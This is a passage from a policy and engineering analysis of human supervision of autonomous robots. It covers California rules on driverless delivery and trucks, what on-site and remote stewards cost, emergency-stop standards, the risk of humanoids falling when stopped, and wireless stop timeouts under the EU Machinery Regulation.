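The sponsor of both bills, Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, then introduced AB 33. It would prohibit an autonomous vehicle without a human operator from delivering commercial goods directly to a home, or to a business for its own use or for retail sale. In July 2025, all 11 members of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted for the *Resolution supporting California State Assembly Bill No. 33* (2025).

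AB 33's scope is odd if the purpose is road safety. The bill would require a human operator for a van full of groceries but might not for a much heavier truck that moves goods between two warehouses, depending on how a court reads "for its use". The wording fits the purpose of protecting delivery jobs. There is also some safety reason to have an operator at the curb, where a delivery vehicle stops among pedestrians and somebody has to get the goods out, but the requirement does not depend on how dangerous the stop is.

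California's motor vehicle agency, by contrast, opened its permits to driverless heavy trucks in April 2026. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued in August, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). The union says the new rules could eventually cause about 400,000 people to lose their jobs, according to Bonk (2026) in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. Later that month, despite the lawsuit, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies the agency approved for testing, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*.

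### The team at the patient's side

Almost nobody argues against requiring a person on site for remote surgery. In September 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, about 6,000 km away, while a local surgical team stood by the patient throughout. In its 2022 guidelines, the Japan Surgical Society likewise expects a surgeon at the patient's side who can take over if the connection fails.

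A surgical robot is an extreme example of a machine that cannot simply stop. If the link fails during an operation, the instruments are still inside an anaesthetised patient who may be bleeding. Freezing the arms prevents a wrong movement, but someone must then withdraw the instruments, move the robot away (a later section gives the times) and finish the operation by hand.

Requiring people on site is also relatively inexpensive here, because anaesthetists and nurses have to be in the room anyway. Requiring a second surgeon who can complete the procedure is expensive, and it conflicts with one of the main purposes of remote surgery, which is to treat patients in places that lack such a surgeon. A hospital could accept a less specialised surgeon who can control bleeding and close the patient, but then it should choose operations that can safely wait.

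### What a person on site adds

The most obvious advantage of an on-site steward is that they can see the robot directly. A remote operator sees only what the cameras show, which may be only carpet if the robot has fallen on its front. An on-site steward can walk around the robot, hear a shout, smell a hot battery or notice that a child is about to run past, without waiting for a video feed.

An on-site steward can also press a physical stop control and then move whatever is in the way. If a delivery robot stops responding to remote commands while blocking a wheelchair ramp, a remote operator can only send someone, while a person next to it can push it aside in a few seconds.

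Injured people may need physical help before an ambulance arrives, which requires someone on site who is able to give it. One restaurant employee, for example, may be unable to lift a 66 kg humanoid off a child. Before issuing a permit that relies on the steward for rescue, regulators should therefore check that the steward can move the robot, with a lifting device or a second person if necessary. Mueller's proposal called for a "trained" human but did not specify what the training should cover.

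Lastly, on-site stewards do not depend on a network, so each site still has one when a blackout disconnects every remote operator at once. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, a person in each stalled Waymo could have driven it away. But putting a person in every car is an expensive way to guard against a rare event, and a company could get some of the same protection from cars that clear intersections without asking a remote operator.

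All of these advantages shrink as the person gets farther from the robot. A person in the back office of a restaurant is on site in the everyday sense but cannot see the robot. San Francisco solved this by setting a numerical distance limit. San Mateo's wording has no such limit, so an ordinance based on it would have to specify whether "on-site" means in the same building, in the same room or within reach.

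### What it costs

Suppose a company charges $30 an hour for a robot to clean a home, as Tau Robotics does in San Francisco, and a job takes two hours, so the customer pays $60. Suppose also that a steward costs the company $30 an hour in wages, taxes and insurance, and that working on site adds half an hour of paid travel.

| Arrangement | Paid steward time per job | Labor cost per job | Left from $60 |
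|---|---|---|---|
| One on-site steward for one robot | 2.5 hours | $75 | −$15 |
| One remote steward for one robot | 2 hours | $60 | $0 |
| One remote steward for four robots | 0.5 hours | $15 | $45 |
| One on-site steward for five robots in one building | 0.5 hours | $15 | $45 |

If each home needed an on-site steward, the company would have to charge $37.50 an hour to cover the steward, plus the cost of the robot. At that price, a customer might reasonably prefer to have the steward do the cleaning and go without the robot.

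Using a remote steward saves only $15 in travel, however, if that person still watches a single robot. Sharing one steward among several robots saves much more. GUSS has one person supervise eight sprayers. At that ratio, labor would fall to $7.50 a job, but eight kitchens with families in them are much harder to supervise than an orchard with nobody in it.

An on-site steward can also supervise several robots at once. One steward who walks around an office building while five robots clean it costs no more per robot than a remote steward supervising four. An on-site rule therefore hurts services that send single robots to scattered homes much more than it hurts a warehouse, a hotel or an airport. The example also leaves out the cost of carrying the robot to the home, which somebody may have to do. If that takes half an hour of paid time, the cost of remote supervision with one steward for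 four robots doubles to $30.

### The arguments over presence

Companies complain about cost first, but they have better arguments about safety. If a robot works correctly almost all the time, the attendant has almost nothing to do, and people are poor at watching for rare events (a later section covers how their attention fails). A bored attendant may satisfy the permit without giving much protection. The rule could even do harm if the company builds a weaker automatic stop because it expects the attendant to step in.

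Being on site can also endanger the attendant. The clearest example is the tractor driver, whom the rule places on a machine that may roll over. An attendant who walks behind an orchard sprayer would breathe in pesticide, and in a restaurant, the steward is the person most likely to be within reach when a humanoid falls. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* extends this argument to all farm work, saying that fewer people in the fields would mean fewer injuries, from heat illness to strain. That is probably true, though some farmworkers could lose their jobs.

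Supporters reasonably reply to the concern about danger that the attendant does not have to be within reach of the machine. GUSS's employee in the pickup truck is at the field but outside the spray. A rule could set a minimum distance as well as a maximum, so that the attendant is close enough to see the robot and use a wireless stop but too far away for it to fall on them. San Francisco's 30-foot limit allows this, but California's farm rule does not, because it requires the operator to be at the controls.

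Supporters of an on-site requirement can also argue that a person can deal with failures nobody predicted. An automatic stop responds to the hazards its designers thought of, but a waiter who sees a robot pouring soup onto a customer's lap can step in without a rule for that situation. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group Pause AI, told ABC7 San Francisco that it is hard to anticipate what could go wrong with humanoids. She concludes that companies should pause the development of frontier AI. A more modest conclusion is that new types of robot should have an attendant until their typical failures are known.

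Supporters have a weaker reply to the objection about boredom. They can ask for shorter shifts or other duties nearby, but continuous supervision is hard to combine with other work, and an attendant who also serves tables is not supervising the robot "at all times". For a slow robot whose main risk is blocking the way, it would be more honest to require someone in the room who can respond when called.

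Much of the support for presence rules also comes from unions, which want to protect jobs. That does not make the safety arguments wrong. Lind, for instance, also asked about accessibility, emergency response and who is accountable when something goes wrong. But requiring an attendant is an inefficient way to protect employment, because it keeps someone in a job with no useful work to do. San Mateo's severance, redeployment and retraining terms address job losses directly. If those terms survive, the county can judge an on-site steward solely on whether the steward prevents injuries.

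### Why regulators have relaxed the rules

These rules have relied less on evidence than one might hope. San Francisco replaced its ban with permits as a political compromise, after business groups objected and before the city had test results. Walk SF's policy director, Cathy DeLuca, called the outcome "not a perfect solution" but still the strongest regulation of sidewalk robots in the country, according to KTVU.

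Agri-Pulse connects the standards board's new interest in driverless tractors to the arrival of a new chair, Joseph Alioto, in June 2024 and to Cal/OSHA's memo that August. The memo's main point did not need injury statistics, because a machine cannot run over workers who are not in the field. Agreement has been much harder to reach where people remain nearby, because safety then depends on how reliably the machine detects them.

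A presence rule can also block the trials that would produce the data needed to change it. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers made this complaint at the first meeting of the board's advisory committee, Agri-Pulse reported. After the 2022 vote, growers and equipment dealers had asked the board to learn from a trial that Monarch was already running. Data could also come from farms in other states, which use autonomous equipment that far exceeds the limits Cal/OSHA has proposed, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter. Commercial models there run at 8 to 12 miles per hour.

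The advisory committee met three times and watched a field demonstration in Salinas without settling the matter. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for December 1, 2026, eight years after the manufacturers' petition.

California's truck rules are better designed because they require a person to be present only during one stage of permitting. To move to the next stage, a company must complete at least 500,000 test miles and submit a safety case. San Francisco's code also requires monthly incident reports and a summary to the supervisors within a year of the first permit, but its program is too small to provide much evidence about safety. Nine robots driving at top speed for eight hours a day throughout a 180-day permit would cover less than 40,000 miles in total, and serious injuries could easily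 be too rare to appear in that distance.

Regulators who require an attendant on site should count the attendant's interventions as well as the accidents. If a robot injures nobody in a year of supervised work, it may be safe enough to work alone, or its attendant may have regularly stepped in to prevent injuries. A permit could require the company to log each time the attendant stopped or moved the robot, what would probably have happened otherwise, and whether the robot had already begun to stop by itself.

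## What an emergency stop must do

An on-site steward is useful in an emergency mainly because they can stop the robot, but the rules that require a steward describe the stop control only briefly. San Mateo County's resolution calls for accessible kill switches, and San Francisco asks applicants how to bring a delivery robot to a complete stop. Engineering standards are much more detailed, but while they work well for machines that stay put when the power goes off, they work poorly for humanoids, which fall over when they lose power.

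ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, sets the basic rules. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires a stop that works at all times and that a person can start with a single action. IEC 60204-1, a companion standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the electrical equipment.

### From the hand to the brakes

The steward's emergency stop control is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The first edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), also permitted ropes, bars, handles and, for some uses, foot pedals. It required a device at every operator's station and anywhere else people might need one, placed where they could reach it easily and safely.

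Pressing the button forces a pair of electrical contacts apart. Current flows through the contacts while the machine runs, and the machine stops if the current stops, so a cut cable also stops it. Under the 1996 edition, a rigid part of the button had to push the contacts apart, because contacts can weld together and a spring may be too weak to separate them. Many buttons have a second pair of contacts on a separate circuit in case the first circuit fails, but this adds protection only if something checks both circuits. The manual for PLCnext, an industrial control system, warns that its emergency stop software does not detect short circuits between the two, so engineers have to add that check themselves.

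The signal then goes to a safety controller, which is normally separate from the software that plans the robot's movements. The controller cuts the power to the motors, either with heavy-duty switches called contactors or inside the motor drives. On a typical robot arm, springs then clamp the brakes shut, because the brakes need power to stay open. The arm keeps moving for a short distance during this process, and a later section uses that distance to calculate a response window.

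The emergency stop overrides all other functions in every operating mode, but it must not disable fire suppression or any means of freeing a trapped person. Some equipment may also have to stay on. For example, a magnet must not release a steel part it is holding above someone's head, and a robot hand must not let go of a pan of boiling broth.

ISO 13850 also requires designers to make the stop safe enough that nobody has to consider its effects before pressing the button. This is probably the most important clause for stewards. Someone who sees a robot crushing a colleague's hand should not have to work out whether stopping it will make things worse, because the delay would add to the injury.

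### Latching and reset

Once someone presses the button, it stays down, and start commands have no effect until a person deliberately releases that button. The 1996 edition required every pressed button to be released before the machine could run again.

Releasing the button must not restart the machine. IEC 60204-1, as quoted in a manual from the industrial controls maker ABB, states that a reset shall "not restart the machinery but only permit restarting". The person at the button may not be able to see everyone near the machine. Suppose a waiter stops a robot because a child has crawled behind it, and a colleague who doesn't know why it stopped releases the button. The robot should stay still until someone has checked the area and given a separate start command.

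For emergency stops triggered by pulling a long rope, the 1996 edition recommended putting the reset where the whole rope was visible. If that wasn't practicable, it called for instructions that staff inspect the machinery along the rope's full length before resetting. A restaurant could similarly require whoever resets the robot to first find out who stopped it and why.

People also need to know which machine a button stops. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of the 2015 edition, a button may control one section, a whole machine or a group of machines, but what it controls must be clear at the button. With three identical robots in a dining room, someone could easily stop the wrong one.

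### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1 divides stops into categories according to what happens to the power.

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and brakes or friction do the rest | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and hold it there | On | No |

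A category 0 stop is the simplest and depends on the fewest parts, but it is not always the fastest. A heavy saw blade can keep spinning for a long time after the power goes off, even though its motor could have slowed it quickly. A category 1 stop uses the motor to slow the machine, so it relies on a drive that may itself be faulty. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped.

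A Category 2 stop is useful for ordinary pauses because the machine can resume without powering up again. It is unsuitable for emergencies because a software fault or a stray command could set the powered machine moving. A protective stop may leave the power on if another safety function monitors whether the robot stays still.

For a robot arm, the designer chooses between a category 0 and a category 1 emergency stop in a risk assessment, and either can be safe. A two-legged humanoid needs powered motors to stand, and only a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the robot has stopped, but the rules forbid category 2 for emergency stops.

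### A backup for other protection

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop is a "complementary protective measure" and must not replace guards or other safety functions. Designers are supposed to remove hazards first, then add barriers and protective stops for the hazards that remain. The emergency stop is for cases where all these measures have failed or something unexpected happens.

In 2021, an engineer at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, began work on three robots without realizing that only two were off, according to Fortune (2023), which cites The Information's interviews with two unnamed witnesses. The third robot pinned the engineer against a surface and drew blood from the engineer's back and arm. Another worker hit an emergency stop, and the engineer got free.

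The button probably prevented a worse injury, but another person had to press it, and by then the robot had already hurt the engineer. Isolating all three robots from their power supply before anyone approached would have been the proper protection. Under the standard, an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start. A different robot might have kept hold of the engineer after stopping, since brakes that lock an arm in place can pin a person. The 2025 standard for industrial robots therefore has a clause on moving a robot without drive power, which rescuers may need to do.

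Permits that rely on a steward and a kill switch treat a backup as the main safeguard. A county could reasonably require both, but it should first ask what the robot does if nobody presses the switch.

### How reliable the stop has to be

A stop button can fail unnoticed because the robot works normally until someone needs to stop it. Engineers call this a dangerous failure. ISO 13849-1, a standard on safety-related control systems, grades safety functions by how often such failures occur on average, from performance level a (least reliable) to e (most reliable).

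| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

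These rates are low for one robot, but the failures add up across a large fleet. A thousand robots that each work eight hours a day accumulate 2.9 million hours a year. At the worst rate for level c, about nine of their stop functions would fail dangerously each year, compared with about three at the worst rate for level d. Such a failure contributes to an injury only if someone presses the button in an emergency before anyone has discovered the fault.

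Regular testing makes that much less likely. The 1996 edition of ISO 13850 listed periodic testing among the things to consider for buttons that people seldom use. A steward could press the button at the start of each shift, which takes only a few seconds on a wheeled robot and gives the steward practice at finding it.

### What changed for industrial robots in 2025

Before its 2025 edition, ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, required roughly level d for every safety-related control function. Matthias Umbreit, who is active in ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the new edition largely abandons this rule. It gives each safety function its own default level, and a designer must carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment to depart from it.

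The default for an emergency stop is level c, while a protective stop gets level d, so the machine's automatic stop has to be more reliable than the steward's button. That makes sense in a factory, where workers may rely on the automatic stop every time they step near the robot and hardly ever touch the button. It is less suitable when the steward is the main protection under a permit, so the regulator could ask for level d on the button as well, although the steward's attention is likely to be a bigger weakness than the wiring.

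The new edition sets less strict requirements for very weak robots. It puts robots that pose no significant hazard into a separate class, for which level b is usually enough, and includes a test of the maximum force they can exert. Most industrial robots fall into the other class.

The edition also requires a "normal stop" that brings the robot to rest without dropping its load, for example at the end of a shift. One purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If the emergency stop is the only convenient way to stop a robot, workers will use it whenever they want a break. Repeated hard stops can wear out brakes and gears, and colleagues may stop treating a pressed button as a sign of danger. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of the part on robots themselves, has separate clauses for the emergency, protective and normal stops.

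In September 2026 the European Commission listed the new edition in the EU's Official Journal. Robot makers who follow it can now presume they meet the matching safety requirements of EU machinery law. The new edition still does not cover restaurants.

### The enabling switch

An emergency stop works only if someone presses it, and a person who has fainted or panicked may not. People who work inside the fence with a moving robot, for example to teach it a new movement, often carry an enabling switch as well. The robot can move only while they hold the switch in its middle position. In the usual reduced-speed mode, it moves no faster than 250 mm per second.

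The switch has three positions because frightened people react in different ways. Some let go, which returns the switch to its first position, and others clench their fist, which pushes it into the third. Both positions stop the robot. An older two-position switch would keep the robot moving if the person clenched their fist. After clenching, the person has to let go completely before they can enable movement again.

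According to IBF Solutions, the new defaults require level d for the enabling function, which triggers a protective stop. The enabling function is therefore supposed to be more reliable than the emergency stop, and it also stops the robot if the person drops the handset.

A steward could use an enabling switch for a short, risky task, such as walking a humanoid through a crowded lobby. It would be a poor way to supervise a robot all day, because hands get tired. A steward can also hold the switch halfway while looking at their phone, so a held switch doesn't prove that anyone is watching the robot.

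### When stopping makes the robot fall

All of these rules assume that a machine is safer without power. That is true of a robot arm bolted to the floor but not of a humanoid. Prather and Keller point out that existing safety standards implicitly assume a fixed or stable base. The description of *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU, compares a humanoid with suddenly braked joints to a standing pendulum that falls uncontrollably.

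There is little time to react when a humanoid falls. A rough calculation can treat the robot as a rigid pole 163 cm tall, the height of the average humanoid, with its weight spread evenly. If it starts from rest, leaning 5 degrees, it hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds. Its head lands at almost 7 metres per second (25 km/h), faster than if the head had been dropped straight down from the same height. A robot with limp joints would crumple instead, which might be gentler but is harder to predict. Nearly all humanoids have hard shells of metal, carbon fiber or plastic.

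Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by a vendor of safety technology, warns that a humanoid's fall after an emergency stop may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. The vendor has an interest in the problem, but the physics supports the warning. If a humanoid is about to bump into a seated diner at walking pace, the collision might only cause a bruise, but cutting the robot's power could make it fall on the diner and break a bone.

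It also violates the principle that nobody should have to think before pressing the button. The steward would need to judge which way the robot is leaning, who is standing on that side and whether a fall would be worse than the current danger. Few people could do that in a second, and a steward who has been told about the risk of a fall may hesitate when a hard stop is the right choice.

In the video of the dancing robot in Cupertino, one employee held the robot while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in its companion app, according to TechSpot (The Daily Beast described a remote control). If the app was the only way to stop the robot, the design was poor, because unlocking a phone and finding the right menu takes more than one action, and an ordinary phone has no latching button.

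One online commenter asked why the robot had no big red power button on its back. A button that cut the power could have made the robot collapse onto the employees holding it or onto a table. The employees probably needed only a normal stop, which would have ended the dance and left the robot standing, because someone had started the routine by accident and the robot's balance seems to have been working. In an emergency, they would have needed a button that also brought the robot down safely.

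### Ways to bring a humanoid down safely

Prather and Keller's report suggests grading robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The levels are examples for future committees to consider, not requirements.

| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once |
| 1 | Applies brakes |
| 2 | Curls up to take less space and cover dangerous parts, whatever is around it |
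| 3 | Checks its surroundings, then moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can |
| 3-1 | Does the same, with enough reserve power in the joints to finish if the main supply fails |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger people nearby |

A conventional emergency stop provides levels 0 and 1. At levels 2 and 3, the robot needs working motors after someone has pressed the button. A level 4 robot does not need them because it has already prepared for a failure, for example by holding only poses from which it would collapse away from people.

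A **controlled crouch** seems the most promising option for places open to the public. The robot plants its feet, lowers its body, kneels or sits, and then switches off its motors. This is a category 1 stop. If the robot topples halfway, it does less damage, because the average humanoid's fall releases about 520 joules from standing but only about 190 joules once it has lowered itself by 0.5 metres. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. That is a protective stop, since nobody presses anything, but an emergency stop could use the same movement.

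The main objection is that a crouch needs the robot's sensors, computer and motors to work, and one of them may have caused the emergency. A robot whose balance software has crashed cannot lower itself in a controlled way. A separate safety controller would help with software faults, but not with a broken knee motor. A timer that cuts the power after two seconds, as on other machines, could also cut it before a slow robot has finished crouching.

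A crouch also takes time, and the robot keeps moving until it finishes. Two more seconds is a long time if its hand is crushing someone's fingers. The designer could cut power to the arms immediately and let the legs finish the crouch, but robots also use their arms to balance, and a limp arm may drop whatever it is carrying. The safest compromise may be to release the grip on a person but keep hold of a pan, though the robot would have to distinguish between the two.

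A **support frame** avoids most of these problems. If the robot hangs from an overhead gantry by a harness, the steward can cut the power without the robot falling. This works in a laboratory or at a fixed workstation, although a business that can keep its robot under a gantry may not need one with legs. A frame is of little use for a robot that has to carry plates between tables.

An **exclusion zone** keeps people out of the way in case the robot falls. Prather and Keller give the example of a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, extended in the direction it is moving. They stress that this is an illustration, not a recommended limit. For a robot of average height, this zone would cover about 8.3 square metres, before allowing for movement or outstretched arms. If someone enters the zone, the robot could keep both feet on the ground and hold a pose from which it would fall away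 from them.

A warehouse could mark out that much floor, but a busy restaurant could not, and a robot surrounded by diners has no safe direction to fall. An exclusion zone also weakens the commercial case for humanoids. The robotics executive Melonie Wise told Tech Briefs that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance from people and objects, whereas the core value of a humanoid is to touch things. A humanoid cannot help someone out of bed, for example, unless that person is inside its exclusion zone.

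Padding and air bags can reduce injuries if all other measures fail. A wheeled base that stays upright without power removes most of the risk of falling, and a regulator could reasonably ask why a robot for a flat dining room needs legs.

For a humanoid in a public place, the best design would probably combine a crouch with a modest clear area. The steward's button would start the crouch, and the robot would cut its own power once it was down. The steward should stay outside the clear area, so a button on the robot's back cannot be the only one. A wireless control can solve this, but it raises other problems, which the next section covers.

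### Proving that the stop works

A maker can calculate a performance level for a button and its wiring because parts wear out at fairly predictable rates. But a crouch can fail even when every component works, because it also depends on the floor, the load, the robot's speed and whether someone bumps into it. Prather and Keller therefore argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, and that success rates in realistic tests would be better. Carmakers already analyze a similar problem, since an automated car can misjudge a situation without any part failing.

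No standard test for this exists yet. The report proposes one in which testers push a robot off balance and record how often it recovers, how hard it lands and what position it ends up in. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one crouch in a thousand fails, a maker would need about 3,000 successful crouches in a row, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

ISO is writing a safety standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. According to ISO's *Robotics*, it was a committee draft at stage 30.20 in mid-2026, meaning that committee members had begun to comment on it. National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft before ISO can publish it. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reported that in September 2025 Prather expected the new standards for humanoids to take another 18 to 36 months, which would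 mean publication between March 2027 and September 2028.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, could resolve the conflict over stop categories. It is planned as a standard for a particular type of machine, and such standards take precedence over general ones such as ISO 13850. The committee could permit an emergency stop that leaves a humanoid's leg motors on, perhaps with strict monitoring, or it could keep the existing rule and require the robot to crouch before the power goes off. Crouching seems better where there is room, because a robot that remains standing under power can still fall later.

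Even a finished standard would not cover the robots that worry San Mateo County, because it is limited to industrial settings. It also excludes any robot whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. For other settings, the draft's summary refers readers to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. But that standard only requires designers to minimize instability and, as Prather and Keller note, does not address robots that balance actively. In the meantime, companies that deploy humanoids have to bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, according to Sipes (2026) in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*.

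A county that wants to issue permits before then could ask the maker to press the emergency stop while the robot is standing, walking, carrying a full tray and performing its most energetic routine, with nobody nearby. An inspector would measure how far from the robot's starting point any part of it or its load landed. If the robot falls over, the permit should require everyone, including the steward, to stay at least that far away.

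## Stopping and overriding a robot from a distance

A steward who keeps clear of a humanoid in case it falls needs a wireless stop control, and a steward in another city also needs a network connection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has rules for both situations and applies from January 20, 2027.

### The supervisor in the EU Machinery Regulation

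The regulation defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising "autonomous mobile machinery". These are mobile machines that perform their essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. The supervisor is normally a reachable steward. The regulation describes the work as "non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor can do something else until the machine sends an alert, much as Germany's technical supervisor can.

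The machine must show the supervisor completely and accurately how it is operating, how it is moving and whether its position is safe. It must also alert the supervisor to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or imminent, that requires intervention.

The supervisor can only stop the machine remotely, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. If a cleaning robot gets stuck in front of a fire door, for example, the supervisor can send it to an alcove. Someone who guides the robot around the building by remote control, such as with a joystick, is instead a "driver" under the regulation, which has separate stopping rules for remote-controlled machines.

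These actions must be possible only while the machine's protective devices work and the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or through cameras. This condition is sensible for starting a robot, but it also covers stopping one. Taken literally, it means that a supervisor whose video fails would also lose the remote stop, just when it might be needed most. A maker can avoid this problem by having the robot stop itself when the video fails and by keeping the emergency stop separate from the supervisory function.

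If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. The text is less clear about whether anyone has to be at the screen. An active but unattended system seems to satisfy the wording, though hardly the purpose. The clause also doesn't specify how quickly a robot must stop if the function fails during a task, and it applies only "where relevant", which gives makers some room to argue that their robot doesn't need a supervisor.

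The regulation requires protection against collisions that does not depend on the supervisor. The machine must work inside a guarded enclosure, detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Its control system must keep performing the safety functions even when the supervisor has ordered a movement. If a child is playing in the alcove, the cleaning robot must not run into the child, even if someone in an office sent it there.

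The regulation excludes road vehicles and farm tractors that have their own EU approval rules, as well as many household appliances and research machines in temporary laboratory use. It probably covers a humanoid that carries luggage in a hotel. A humanoid for the home is a harder case, since its maker might argue that it is a household appliance. The regulation governs how makers design machines, but member states may add rules to protect the people who use them, so a government could still require an on-site steward.

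### From the robot's camera to its brakes

A remote stop has to pass through several steps, and each one takes time.

| Step | What happens | Where delay enters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera takes pictures | At 30 pictures a second, an event can wait 33 milliseconds (ms) for the next one |
| Encoding | A processor compresses the video | Stronger compression can take longer, but leaves less to send |
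| Network | Radio and cables carry the video to the steward | Weak signal, congestion and repeat transmissions, plus about 5 ms per 1,000 km of fiber-optic cable |
| Screen | A computer decodes and displays the video | Software may hold the video back briefly to make it smoother |
| Person | The steward notices, understands and decides | Often the longest delay, which a later section covers |
| Command | The network carries the order back | The same network delays, plus any check on who sent the order |
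| Machine | The controller acts on the order | Processing, then the time needed to slow down |

Because of transmission delay, the steward sees where the robot was a moment ago and sends commands based on that old picture. Suppose the video is 150 ms old when it appears and the command takes another 100 ms to arrive. In that quarter of a second, a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 38 cm, and a truck at 25 metres per second covers more than 6 metres. These figures exclude the distance covered while the steward reacts and the machine brakes.

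When surgeons in New York operated remotely on a patient in Strasbourg in 2001, an average of 155 ms passed between a surgeon's hand movement and its appearance on the screen. Encoding and decoding the video took about 70 ms of that, nearly as long as sending the signals across the Atlantic and back. The team had reserved capacity on a fiber-optic network, whereas a delivery robot shares a mobile network with other users nearby, so its delay can change from one second to the next.

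Companies seldom publish such figures for their commercial fleets. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires makers of driverless vehicles to describe the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and a remote assistant, and to explain how they tested that operations remain safe with those delays. It sets no limit on the delay. The maximum matters more for safety than the average, because a link that is usually fast can still freeze for two seconds at a busy junction.

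A frozen picture can be more dangerous than a blank screen, because the steward may keep trusting it. An empty corridor looks the same whether the video is live or three seconds old, so the screen should show the age of the picture and make it obvious when the video stops updating. The robot should also check the age of each command. It should discard a late order to move, because somebody may have since stepped in front of it, but always obey a late order to stop.

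California addressed delay in SB 1246, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), public safety requires people who remotely control vehicles, or give them remote input, to be in the United States, because longer distances risk longer delays. But the act requires only remote drivers, not remote assistants, to be in the country.

Distance adds a modest delay. Light in a fiber-optic cable takes at least 56 ms to travel the 11,200 km from San Francisco to Manila, compared with about 21 ms to New York. A car travelling at 43 km/h moves about 40 cm in the extra 35 ms. That could matter to a remote driver braking for a cyclist, but it hardly matters to a remote assistant who has several seconds to decide whether a traffic light is red. An overloaded mobile mast could easily add more delay than the distance to Manila does.

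Even with a fast link, a remote operator can't sense everything a person on site can. The DMV's explanation of its draft rules called a remote driver "akin to a test driver", but San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected that a test driver can use their own senses. More cameras and microphones would narrow this gap, but would also give the network more data to carry.

From July 2028, SB 1246 requires makers to secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they project, and enough staff to respond immediately. This addresses the queue that formed during the San Francisco blackout. However, the staffing duty has an exception for wider telecommunications failures outside the maker's direct control. A long power cut can shut down mobile masts as well as traffic lights, so the exception may apply in some of the emergencies that prompted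 the law.

### Why losing the signal must stop the robot

A wireless stop could send a single message when the steward presses a button. But if the battery is flat or the robot has gone behind a steel door, the message never arrives and the robot keeps going. The steward might not know that the stop has failed.

Safety engineers therefore design the handset to send a "keep running" message several times a second. The robot's safety controller restarts a timer whenever it receives a valid message, and stops the robot if the timer runs out. Pressing the stop button ends the messages, but so does a flat battery, a broken handset or a lost connection. A wired emergency stop works on the same principle.

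Each message also needs a serial number or a time stamp. Otherwise a delayed or replayed message could keep the robot running after the steward has pressed the button. A good handset also sends an explicit stop message, which usually arrives long before the timer runs out. If that message gets lost, the timeout limits how late the robot can stop.

The Machinery Regulation similarly requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if they receive a stop signal, if a safety-related part has a fault, or if no "validation signal" arrives within a specified time. The regulation lets the maker set that time.

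A wheeled robot might move at 1.5 metres per second and have a timeout of 0.5 seconds. If the connection fails just after a valid message, the robot continues at full speed for half a second and covers 0.75 metres. It then brakes at a constant rate for 0.4 seconds, averaging half its starting speed, and covers another 0.30 metres, for a total of 1.05 metres. It would still hit someone standing a metre in front of it, though at low speed.

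A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes more false stops. The table shows this tradeoff for the same robot, assuming the handset sends ten messages a second and the network loses 1% of them at random.

| Timeout | Lost messages in a row that cause a stop | Travel, including braking | False stops in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2 | 0.60 m | 3 or 4 an hour |
| 0.3 s | 3 | 0.75 m | One every 28 hours |
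| 0.5 s | 5 | 1.05 m | One every 32 years |
| 1.0 s | 10 | 1.80 m | Practically never |

Real networks tend to lose messages in clusters, so half a second is a harder choice than it looks on these assumptions. If a closing lift door blocks the signal for 0.6 seconds, six messages in a row are lost and a robot with a half-second timeout stops, however reliable the link is the rest of the day. A maker can find a suitable timeout only by measuring the signal in the building where the robot will work.

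False stops are a safety problem. Staff who have to restart a robot several times an hour may ask for a longer timeout, or leave the handset on a shelf near the robot, where the signal is strong but nobody is holding it. If the robot is a humanoid, each false stop also makes it crouch or possibly fall.

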